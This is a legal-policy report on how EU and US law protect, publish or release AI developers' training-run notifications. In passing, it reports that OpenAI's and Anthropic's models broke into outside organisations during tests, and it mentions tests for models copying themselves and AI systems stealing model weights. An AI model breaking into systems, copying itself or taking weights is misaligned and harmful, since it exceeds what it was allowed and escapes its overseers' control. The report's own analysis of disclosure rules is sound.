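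The weakness is that A's advisers may later work for other AI companies. If an adviser takes a job with A or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation does not forbid them from taking the job, and they may still remember what they read.

### What a provider can do after a leak

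A court can stop a disclosure that the Commission has announced, but it cannot undo a leak. Article 78 sets no penalty for the Commission and no compensation for the provider, so a provider whose notification leaked would have to rely on other law.

Its main claim would be for damages under Article 340 of the Treaty. It would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, an actual loss, and a direct causal link between the two. It would normally have five years to bring the claim.

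Such claims can succeed. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), Stanley Adams's former employer had identified him as an informant with the help of documents that the Commission gave it. The Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality, but ordered it to compensate him for only half his loss because he was partly responsible for it.

A developer would often have a harder case than Adams. It might be unable to show whether the leak came from the Commission, an outside expert or its own staff, especially if many people had read the notification. It would also have to estimate how much money it lost because competitors learned of its plans a few months early. Trade secret law might offer a quicker remedy against a rival that used the leaked information, since national courts can order the rival to stop. It would be less useful against a newspaper that published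 in the public interest. The Commission could discipline an official who leaked the information, but that would not compensate the developer.

### The Commission's own security

In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a new model. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had not decided who would use it. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier named the AI Office, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy, as possible recipients.

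Politico asked what safeguards the Commission was preparing, since access to the model could itself create a security risk. Regnier replied that the Commission would take precautions where needed, but gave no specifics. His answer added little to what Article 78(2) already required. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, had raised a similar concern in April, when it asked the Commission to protect models better in its draft rules on evaluations.

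The final rules, adopted in July, require the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions in each decision that requires access, and to assess the security of outside evaluators. The Commission still has only a general duty to take adequate measures for its own computers. The rules set no standard for these computers to meet before they hold a model's weights, and they do not require an outside audit.

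The Commission can require a provider to turn off any logs that record how evaluators use a model, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. A provider that could see the tests might train its model to pass them. But turning off logs could also make theft harder to detect, because companies use them to notice when someone copies files without permission. The Commission could reduce this risk by hiding the evaluators' questions while leaving on the logs that record data leaving the provider's network.

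A stolen notification would do much less damage than stolen weights. But the AI Office receives notifications from all the largest developers that plan to sell in Europe, and a foreign intelligence service might find the collection more useful than any single filing. The Commission could reduce this risk by improving security and by keeping less information. For example, once officials have checked a developer's calculation, they could keep the total compute and delete the description of the hardware. They would then have less evidence if the estimate later proved misleading, so deletion would make sense only when they were confident in the figure.

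## What the Commission publishes, and how an outsider can ask for more

Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of business secrets. An outsider who wants more can read what developers publish or request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to its institutions' documents.

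### What the list must contain

The duty is set out in a single sentence that specifies very little. A list of models would almost have to name them, and a reader would expect it to name their providers too. The sentence does not require the Commission to give a model's training compute or notification date, or to say whether the model was listed because its provider notified it or because the Commission designated it. It also sets no deadline for the first edition and no fixed interval for updates.

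The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, similarly requires the Commission to publish the list of very large platforms and search engines in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette (Article 33(6)). That requirement has no exception for business secrets and hardly needs one, because each listed service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model can meet the condition for systemic risk before anyone outside the company knows it exists, which may be why the AI Act includes the exception.

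It is unclear whether the Commission's list should include unreleased models. Article 52(6) covers every model with systemic risk, and a model can cross the compute threshold during training. On a literal reading, the Commission should add the model at that point, and the instruction to keep the list up to date supports this. But a plan to launch a model is usually a business secret until the company announces it. The Commission could name the provider and leave out the model, though rivals would still learn that the company had something new.

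The best reading is probably that the Commission may wait until the company announces or releases the model, and must then add it to the list promptly. By then the provider has little left to keep confidential. The entry would show only that the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or that the Commission considers it as capable as the most advanced models. Some developers keep their compute figures private, but rivals would learn little from knowing that a model had passed a threshold many of them have also passed.

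It is less clear whether the list should include models whose classification is in dispute. The rules still apply to them during the dispute, which suggests that it should. But if the provider wins, the Commission will have to withdraw its public description of the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission could avoid most of the unfairness to the provider by marking the entry as contested.

### Whether the Commission has published a list

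The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission's main pages give no sign of a list. The Commission's online edition of Article 52, which shows the Act as of 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines on general-purpose models but not to a list. The Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that the AI Office has received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since August 2025, but it does not mention a list.

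People would expect to find a public list through the page on the provision that requires it, though the Commission may have published one somewhere less obvious.

A delay could have innocent explanations. Because older models have a later deadline, an early list might have left out several well-known ones and misled readers about which models pose systemic risk. The Commission may also have wanted to settle disputes over classification first. Neither reason would justify waiting indefinitely, since the Commission could publish an incomplete list and label it as such.

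An outsider can do little to force publication. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state or another EU institution, such as the Parliament, to sue the Commission for failing to act. A private person can generally sue only if the Commission should have adopted an act addressed to that person, or one that concerns them directly and individually. A journalist who wants a public list would struggle to meet that test. Anyone who lives in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, but the Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission.

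### The companies questioned in August 2026

The Commission's first formal requests for information under the AI Act show how it handles companies' names when no provision requires it to publish them. It sent the requests on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq.

The later date cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a spokesman had confirmed the requests. Mätzler's date is probably correct, since his firm represents AI providers and he quotes the title of the request. The 29th was a Saturday, and *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) mentions a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote that weekend, which may have caused the confusion.

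The reported number of companies also varies. The spokesman gave a total of more than 30 in the US, Europe and Asia. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, which together roughly match the spokesman's total. Mondaq and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) instead give more than 30 for the copyright requests alone.

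Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which broke the story, reported that the Commission's Virkkunen did not specify which companies had received requests. According to Nemko Digital, Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received one, and none had responded before publication. The Star reported that the Commission still had not identified the recipients as of 1 September.

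Virkkunen named two of the recipients in an interview with a group of European news agencies. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which carried the German agency's report of 9 October, identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that several unnamed Chinese companies also received requests. krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* adds Google and says that the Commission asked all the large developers, but gives no source for this. That claim is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's earlier explanation, reported by Nemko Digital, that the Commission did not ask every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

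The Commission therefore withheld the companies' names for more than six weeks, until a commissioner disclosed two of them in an interview. Both companies had already admitted that their models broke into outside organisations during tests, so news that the Commission had questions for them would have surprised few people. This is weak evidence about notifications, but it suggests that the Commission is more willing to confirm what the public already assumes than to reveal what the public doesn't expect.

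The requests also suggest how long the list of models should be. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. If those providers are the ten or so companies that Virkkunen described, the Commission knew of at least that many with models that belong on the list. The number of models could be higher, because one company may have several and the Commission did not question every provider.

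### What developers publish themselves

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content it used for training, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The summary must follow a European Commission template with three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and describes the types of data, such as text or video. The second lists the sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the provider processed the data, for example to remove illegal content.

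The template requires more detail about some sources than others to protect trade secrets. For scraped data, the provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), say when it collected the data and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For user data, the provider must say which of its services the data came from but does not have to disclose personal information.

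An outsider can learn a little about the training run from this. If a company collected data until March 2026 and used all of it, training cannot have ended before then. But the provider gives only a broad range for the amount of each type of data. Estimated compute is proportional to the amount of data, so a tenfold range in data leaves a tenfold range in estimated total compute, even for someone who knows the number of parameters. The Commission's description of the template does not mention training compute.

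The summary also comes too late to reveal a training run in progress, because the provider does not have to publish it until the model reaches the EU market. After that, a provider that trains the model on additional data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a significant difference. Outsiders could learn from these updates about further training that the provider had not announced.

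Compliance has been patchy. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests of August 2026 went to companies that had not published detailed summaries or taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office. The duty to publish had begun a year earlier, but some of these companies may have had only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027. A provider of an older model can also leave gaps if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as the summary states and justifies them.

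Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice publish summaries of the safety frameworks and model reports they send to the AI Office, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk (Measure 10.2). The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models.

The published summary of a model report should outline the results of the risk assessment and the company's safeguards. The company can remove anything that, if published, would make its safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The company makes these judgements first, and outsiders cannot easily challenge them because they have not seen the full report.

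The documentation form in the Code's Transparency chapter includes training compute. It is for the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build products on the model, and not all of them receive every item. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information, but does not require them to. Companies that have not signed the Code do not have to publish a safety summary, because the AI Act does not require one.

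The Digital Services Act is stricter with large platforms. They must publish their risk assessments and audit reports within three months of receiving each audit, but may remove confidential information and details that would endanger security. The public therefore sees redacted versions of the documents the regulator holds, rather than summaries the companies wrote for publication.

An outsider who reads everything a developer has published about a model may learn what data the developer used and what risks it says it found, but may not learn how much compute it used or when it notified the Commission. They would need to see the notification to check whether it was on time.

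### Making a request

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right of access to documents that the EU institutions hold. The right covers documents that an institution received from someone else, including notifications. Applicants do not have to give a reason, and a rival developer can apply as easily as a journalist. When the Commission decides what to release, it must assume that everyone will be able to read it.

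The request must be precise enough for officials to identify the document. This is easy if the applicant wants the notification for a model that is already on sale. Someone looking for unknown models could ask for every notification the Commission received between two dates, or for any internal list of models with systemic risk. The request for a list may be more likely to succeed, because the Commission must publish much of what such a list would contain.

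The Commission does not have to create a new document to answer a request. In *Typke v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice held that information in a database counts as an existing document if staff can extract it with the database's ordinary search tools. A table of notifications by date might therefore be available if the AI Office's filing system can produce one routinely, but a new analysis of which companies notified late would not be.

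The Commission must answer within 15 working days of registering the request. It can take another 15 in exceptional cases, such as a request for a very large number of documents. During this time it must consult the provider, unless it is already clear whether it should release the document.

The provider cannot veto the release, but its reply helps officials more if it identifies the sensitive sentences and explains the likely harm than if it claims that the whole notification is confidential. If the Commission decides to release a document despite the provider's objections, it normally gives advance warning so that the provider has time to ask the General Court to suspend the decision.

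### Grounds for refusing

The Commission would most likely cite the exception for commercial interests in Article 4(2) of the regulation. To do so, it must explain how release would specifically harm the provider and show that the risk is reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. This is easy to show for the notification of an unannounced model. For a model already on sale, releasing the date of notification seems unlikely to harm any provider except one that missed the deadline. The total compute is a closer case, because rivals could use it to estimate the developer's costs or the efficiency of its methods.

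Article 4(2) also protects the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. A notification does not by itself start an investigation, so this exception is weaker when the AI Office has only filed the document. It becomes much stronger if the Commission starts examining whether the company notified on time. The answers to the August 2026 requests are also easier to withhold, because such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. According to Nemko Digital, the questions covered protection against theft of models by people or other AI systems, so many of the answers would be too sensitive to release anyway.

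Neither exception applies if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The applicant has to show this, and the courts have generally not accepted broad appeals to transparency. In *LPN v Commission* (2013), which concerned documents about a Portuguese dam, the Court of Justice required specific reasons why the public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality. A general wish to know more about AI would probably not be enough, but an applicant would have a better argument if a model had already caused serious harm and the notification could show whether the Commission knew about it beforehand.

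Under Article 4(1), the Commission must refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine public security, however strong the public's interest in it. The courts also give institutions wide discretion in judging whether release would have that effect. The Commission could reasonably use this exception to withhold the location of a large cluster or how it is protected, but using it to withhold the name of a model on sale would be an abuse.

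If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. For a released model's notification, it might disclose the names, the date and perhaps the total compute, but black out the description of the hardware. Almost every line of an unreleased model's notification would help a rival, so partial access might reveal very little. The exceptions apply only for as long as the content justifies protection, so an applicant who is refused before a launch can apply again afterwards.

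A refusal can also reveal that a notification exists, for example if a journalist asks for the notification of a particular unannounced model and the Commission replies that release would harm the developer's commercial interests. The regulation does not expressly allow the Commission to refuse to say whether it holds an ordinary business document. Officials would have to word a refusal carefully, especially if the applicant had guessed the model's name correctly.

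### Whether the Commission could presume confidentiality

The Commission must normally examine each document before refusing access. For some categories of documents, the courts allow it to presume that release would cause harm and to refuse without examining each one. The applicant can then try to show that the presumption does not cover a particular document or that an overriding public interest justifies releasing it. This is difficult in practice for someone who has not read the document.

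The leading case is *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010). A German glassmaker that had received state aid asked for documents from the Commission's files on that aid. The Court of Justice noted that the state aid rules allowed only the member state responsible for the aid to consult the file. A company that got the same documents through an access request would bypass those rules. The court therefore accepted a general presumption that releasing the file would undermine the purpose of the investigation.

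The court extended this reasoning to merger files in *Commission v Agrofert Holding* (2012). This is the closest parallel for AI developers, because companies planning a large merger must also notify the Commission and give it commercial information they would rather keep private. The court accepted a presumption against disclosure for the documents the Commission exchanges with these companies, even after it has finished reviewing the merger.

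The Commission could make the same argument about training notifications. A rival that obtained them through Regulation 1049/2001 would bypass Article 78 and the strict conditions on access to the file in fine proceedings. The Commission could add that legislators decided in Article 52(6) which information about these models should be public, and that they chose a list rather than the notifications.

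In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), the court took a more individual approach. The European Medicines Agency had decided to release a partly redacted report on a clinical trial, and the drug's maker wanted the agency to presume that the entire report was confidential. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the court on the case, supported a presumption, but the judges rejected the company's appeal. They held that an institution may rely on a presumption where one exists, but can always examine the document instead. A company that objects to release must explain specifically how releasing each passage would harm it.

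The judgment would help the Commission if it wanted to release part of a notification over a developer's objections. It is less helpful to an applicant facing a refusal, because the court did not forbid presumptions. The applicant would do better to argue that notifications are unlike the documents in the earlier cases. State aid and merger files belong to proceedings that lead to a decision, while developers submit most notifications only to report that a model has crossed a threshold. Notifications are also fairly short, so officials do not need a presumption to spare them from reading thousands of pages.

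The applicant could also point out that, under the EU's merger regulation, the Commission publishes the fact that it has received a notification, along with the names of the companies and the sectors involved, while taking account of business secrets. Article 52(6) similarly requires the Commission to publish which models pose systemic risk. It would be odd to presume that an entire document is confidential when the Commission must publish the most important fact in it.

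In *ClientEarth v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused to accept a presumption of confidentiality for draft impact assessments, which examine the likely effects of planned laws. It said that such presumptions are an exception to the normal right of access and must be interpreted strictly. The case is only partly relevant to a file about a company, because it concerned lawmaking, where the court particularly values openness.

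The courts would probably not accept a presumption of confidentiality for an ordinary notification of a model that is already on sale. They would be more likely to accept one if the provider had challenged the classification, because the Commission must then reach a decision and the file contains much more about how the model works. They would be more likely still to accept one if the notification had become evidence in proceedings to fine a company. For an unreleased model, the presumption hardly matters, because the Commission could justify a refusal after reading the document.

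### Challenging a refusal

An applicant who receives a full or partial refusal has 15 working days to send a confirmatory application, which asks the Commission to reconsider. The Commission then has 15 working days to reply, which it can again extend by 15 in exceptional cases. If it does not reply in time, its silence legally counts as a refusal.

The applicant can then complain to the Ombudsman or go to the General Court. A complaint is free. The Ombudsman can inspect the document and has a faster procedure for access cases, but the Commission can ignore the Ombudsman's recommendation. A complaint also does not extend the two-month deadline for going to court, so an applicant who waits for the Ombudsman may lose the chance to sue over the same refusal.

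The General Court can read the document without showing it to the applicant, and can annul a refusal that the Commission has not justified. It cannot order the Commission to release the document. After an annulment, the Commission has to take a new decision, and it may refuse again for a better reason.

Litigation can also delay a release that the Commission has approved. In the PTC case, the medicines agency decided in November 2015 to release the report. A judge suspended the release while the General Court considered the case, and the Court of Justice did not give its final judgment until January 2020. A developer that obtained a similar suspension could keep its notification secret until the model was obsolete, even if it eventually lost the case.

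The ordinary procedure is slow compared with a training run. The two rounds of review can take six weeks without extensions and twelve weeks with both extensions, not counting the time the applicant needs to write the second application. A three-month run could end before the Commission gives its final answer.

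## Reporting training runs to the US Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never finalised its 2024 reporting proposal. A secrecy rule from 2015 would have protected the reports, and it still covers the agency's surveys of defense industries. The rule protects everything a company submits, whereas EU law protects particular facts in a notification. An official who deliberately breaks the American rule can go to prison.

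### From executive order to abandoned proposal

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons.

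The order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act because an executive order cannot by itself oblige a private company to report anything. Section 705 lets the President demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS explained in the Federal Register that AI belonged in such a study because manufacturers of military equipment, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI models. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use and how well they would resist cyberattacks.

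A sceptic could reply that safety tests on a consumer chatbot have little to do with defense production. No court seems to have ruled on this. A ruling would also affect confidentiality, because section 705's confidentiality clause covers only information that the government obtains under that section.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. BIS does not appear to have named them. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the new requirement three days after the survey was sent. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024) called the exercise a "pilot survey".

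A survey records the state of an industry at only one time, so BIS proposed a new section 702.7 of its regulations on 11 September 2024 to get regular updates. It gave the public until 11 October to comment. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy.

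In July 2026 the relevant part still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It is less clear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal. It does not appear to have published a withdrawal notice, but agencies sometimes abandon proposals without one. This matters little in practice, because a proposed rule binds nobody and BIS would probably have to consult the public again before reviving one based on a revoked order.

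BIS also does not appear to have said what it did with the survey answers. The revocation did not require it to return or destroy them, and federal records law lets officials destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. BIS may therefore still hold a description of the leading American developers' plans as of early 2024. Most of those plans are now of little use to a rival, but a description of a company's security measures could stay sensitive for longer.

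BIS still has the power to collect this information, although Trump revoked the instruction to do so. It conducted its 2024 survey without a new regulation and could conduct another the same way.

### What developers would have reported

The proposed duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. A foreign company training a model in its home country would have had nothing to file, unlike under the EU's AI Act.

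Besides training runs above 10^26 operations, companies would have had to report acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second, about the combined speed of 320,000 A100 chips. A cloud company with a cluster this large would have had to report it even if it trained no models of its own.

BIS's definition also required the machines in the cluster to be linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. The executive order's interim definition set the threshold at 100 gigabits per second but counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS dropped the location condition, so its definition could cover a cluster spread over several sites.

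The 10^26 threshold applied to a "training run", which BIS defined as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer that spent 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning would exceed the threshold in total, but could argue that these were two runs, each below it. The European Commission's guidelines mostly avoid this problem by adding up the computation that contributes to a model. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations.

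Companies would have sent their notifications to a dedicated e-mail address by the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each would have covered activities planned for the six months after its due date.

BIS could therefore have learned of a run almost six months before it began. But if a company decided on 16 April to start a run in May, its first notification would not have been due until 15 July, when the run might have been nearly over. The EU's two-week deadline gives less warning of runs planned far in advance, but it works better for runs started at short notice.

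After receiving a notification, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to complete an inadequate response and seven days to answer any request for clarification, although it could have asked for more time to clarify.

The questions had to cover training, model weights, red-teaming, and other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself. BIS could add further topics, so a company could not have known in advance how much it would have to reveal.

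A company with nothing more to report would have had to say so in each of the next seven quarters. Even this message could interest a competitor, because it would show that the company planned no run above the threshold in the next six months.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours for each company if there were 15.

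### The secrecy rule

Section 702.3 of BIS's regulations covers confidentiality and implements section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. Under the statute, officials may not publish or disclose information if the President deems it confidential or if the company that supplied it requests confidentiality. BIS deems every answer to its surveys confidential, so a company does not have to ask.

When BIS adopted the regulation, it explained in the Federal Register (2015) that a request from the company was likely to be redundant but that the statute provided for both routes. For a training notification, a request would still have been a sensible precaution, because it would have removed any doubt about confidentiality. Section 702.3 covers information submitted "in response to a survey", and a company would have sent its first quarterly e-mail before BIS asked it anything. BIS stated in the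 introduction to its proposal that all information submitted under the new rule would be confidential, but it did not propose to change section 702.3.

An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general federal sentencing statute may allow a larger fine. Sending a file to the wrong address by mistake would not be wilful. Section 705(d) gives the company no express right to damages for a leak.

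A company that wilfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells companies that receive its surveys that a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse them from answering. A cloud provider would therefore have to answer a question about a customer's computing even if it had promised the customer confidentiality. If a company gives totals when BIS asked for details, BIS treats that as a failure to comply.

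Presidents have delegated to the Secretary of Commerce their power to lift the secrecy for the sake of national defense. The Secretary has passed it on to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS. The regulation does not require the Under Secretary to consult the company first or to publish reasons.

National defense is a narrow ground for releasing information. The Act's definition includes homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, but not the public's interest in knowing what a regulator knew. If a company reported that its model could help attackers disable power stations, the Under Secretary could release the finding so that operators could protect themselves. Publishing a list of training runs only to inform public debate would be much harder to justify.

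The word "confidential" in section 702.3 does not refer to the "Confidential" level of classified national security information, a distinction BIS made in 2015. An official therefore does not need a security clearance merely because a document is confidential under section 705(d), and the law does not require BIS to keep the document on a classified network. The penalties for leaking it are strict, but the rule sets no standard for storing it.

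The regulation also does not say whether giving an answer to another federal agency counts as disclosure. Since BIS conducts its surveys for other agencies, banning all sharing would defeat much of their purpose. The more natural reading is that officials elsewhere in the government may see the information if they need it for the study, and must then keep it secret themselves.

### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

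Anyone, including a foreign citizen, can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. BIS could rely on two of these to withhold a training notification.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must leave officials no discretion about withholding the information, set particular criteria for withholding it, or refer to particular types of information to be withheld. Section 705(d) appears to qualify because it forbids disclosure except on one stated ground.

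A journalist could still reasonably argue that section 705(d) does not qualify under exemption 3. Congress narrowed the exemption in 1976 because the Supreme Court had applied it to a statute that gave aviation officials broad discretion over what to withhold. Section 705(d) protects whatever the government "deems confidential", which could give officials similar discretion. The argument fails if the company asked for confidential treatment, because officials must then protect the information. Companies therefore have another reason to make the request, even though BIS considers it redundant.

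Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades, courts usually treated compulsory filings as confidential if releasing them was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a South Dakota newspaper's request to the Agriculture Department for the amount each shop received in food stamp payments. The court held that commercial or financial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

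The plan for a training run easily meets this standard, because developers rarely announce such plans and section 702.3 is an assurance of privacy. BIS would not have to show that a competitor could profit from the plan. If the developer later published the size of the run, that figure would no longer be private, but unpublished details of the hardware or test results still would be.

Since 2016, FOIA has also required agencies to release information unless they can reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption, or another law prohibits disclosure. This requirement helps applicants somewhat when an agency relies on exemption 4, but very little when section 705(d) forbids disclosure.

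The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that FOIA's exemptions do not themselves forbid release. For commercial information, the prohibition usually comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets and certain other business information without legal authority. Violators lose their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has held that the Act covers at least as much information as exemption 4. BIS must therefore usually withhold any information that exemption 4 allows it to withhold.

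*Chrysler* also confirmed that a company can sue to stop an agency from releasing its information. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must generally warn companies before releasing documents that may contain their confidential commercial information, which gives the companies time to sue. The person who requested the documents can also sue if the agency refuses to release them.

FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record they can reasonably separate from exempt material, so an applicant could ask BIS to redact the sensitive passages and release the rest. But section 705(d) protects all the information in the filing, so the applicant might receive only a blank form.

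BIS might not even have to admit that it held a notification. US agencies may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the answer would reveal protected information. The courts developed this rule in the 1970s after the CIA refused to discuss the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. If a journalist asked for a particular company's notification of an unannounced run, BIS would have good reason to answer the same way.

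### What happens if section 705 expires

The Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it dozens of times. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the few provisions that stay in force when the Act expires. The Act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. BIS may well have been holding the AI survey answers at the time.

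Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it by another five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress has instead relied on a stopgap law, which Trump signed on 3 September. The law funds the government until 11 December 2026 and extends several expiring authorities, including those for defense production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*.

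If section 705 lapses again, officials might not have to obey its ban on disclosure. Federal law preserves penalties for offences committed before a temporary statute expired, but an official who released a document during the lapse could argue that no ban existed at the time.

A similar problem arose when an export control statute expired. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), the appeals court in Washington allowed the Commerce Department to keep withholding export licence information. But the President had kept the rules in force under separate emergency powers, and section 705 has no obvious substitute of this kind.

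A lapse would probably not make the AI survey answers public, because Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act are permanent and would still protect most of what the companies had submitted. But protection would no longer automatically cover everything in the file, and BIS would have to consider whether each fact was commercial and private. Its position would then be closer to the European Commission's.

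### What Congress can obtain

FOIA states that it gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, but section 705(d) does not mention Congress. A company could point out that another part of the Defense Production Act, on government reviews of foreign investment, expressly allows officials to give confidential information to Congress. It could argue that legislators would have included similar words in section 705(d) if they had wanted the same result.

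The Commerce Department made an argument of this kind in 1975, when a House subcommittee demanded reports in which American companies had described requests to join the Arab boycott of Israel. Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused, citing a confidentiality clause in the export control statute that was worded much like section 705(d). The subcommittee voted to hold him in contempt, and he handed over the reports after it agreed to receive them in closed session.

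Congress later stated in its export laws that they did not authorise officials to withhold information from it. It has not added such a statement to section 705(d), so whether officials can withhold information from Congress under that section remains an open question. But the courts have generally sided with Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), the appeals court in Washington refused to stop the commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves. The court presumed that the subcommittee would handle them responsibly.

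A congressional committee responsible for defense production or technology could probably obtain training notifications, by subpoena if necessary. A member of Congress acting alone normally has no stronger right to them than anyone else who requests them.

The company would then have to trust the committee to keep the notification confidential. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, as Senator Mike Gravel showed in 1971 when he read parts of the secret Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. A member who did the same with a training notification might face discipline from colleagues but not a criminal trial. BIS could reduce this risk by offering a briefing instead, or by letting members read the documents without keeping copies, but it could not insist on either if the committee enforced its subpoena.

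### Storage and leaks

In its 2024 proposal, BIS asked the public how it should collect and store the information, but some respondents had other priorities. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* summarises the response of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, as an objection to the thresholds, which the center argued could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects.

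The Commerce Department proposed that developers e-mail it their plans for the largest training runs in the country. The choice of e-mail deserved attention because a little over a year earlier, in 2023, hackers whom US investigators linked to China had broken into government e-mail accounts hosted by Microsoft, including that of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

The risk was limited because the e-mail would only have had to identify the planned activities. BIS would have told companies separately how to submit the detailed answers, and it normally uses an electronic survey system for this. But a spy with access to that one mailbox could still have learned which American companies planned to train very large models in the next six months, and therefore which ones were worth attacking.

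BIS could have taken several precautions without changing the law. It could have received the notifications through an encrypted portal, as the European Commission does. It could have kept answers about security measures on a classified network, or had officials read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions. Reading documents at the company's offices would have left the least for thieves to steal, but it would also have left BIS with less evidence if it later suspected that a company had misled it.

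### What BIS publishes from other surveys

BIS regularly publishes reports based on its surveys of defense industries. Its 2010 report on counterfeit electronics, for example, used answers from 387 companies and organisations. It gave the total number of counterfeit incidents they had detected, which rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008, without revealing which company had found which parts. BIS evidently does not regard publishing such totals as disclosing any one company's information.

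This approach works well with hundreds of respondents. It would be much harder with 15 AI developers or fewer, because even a total could reveal information about one of them. BIS could still have published some useful figures, such as the share of companies that tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, unless all or none had done so.

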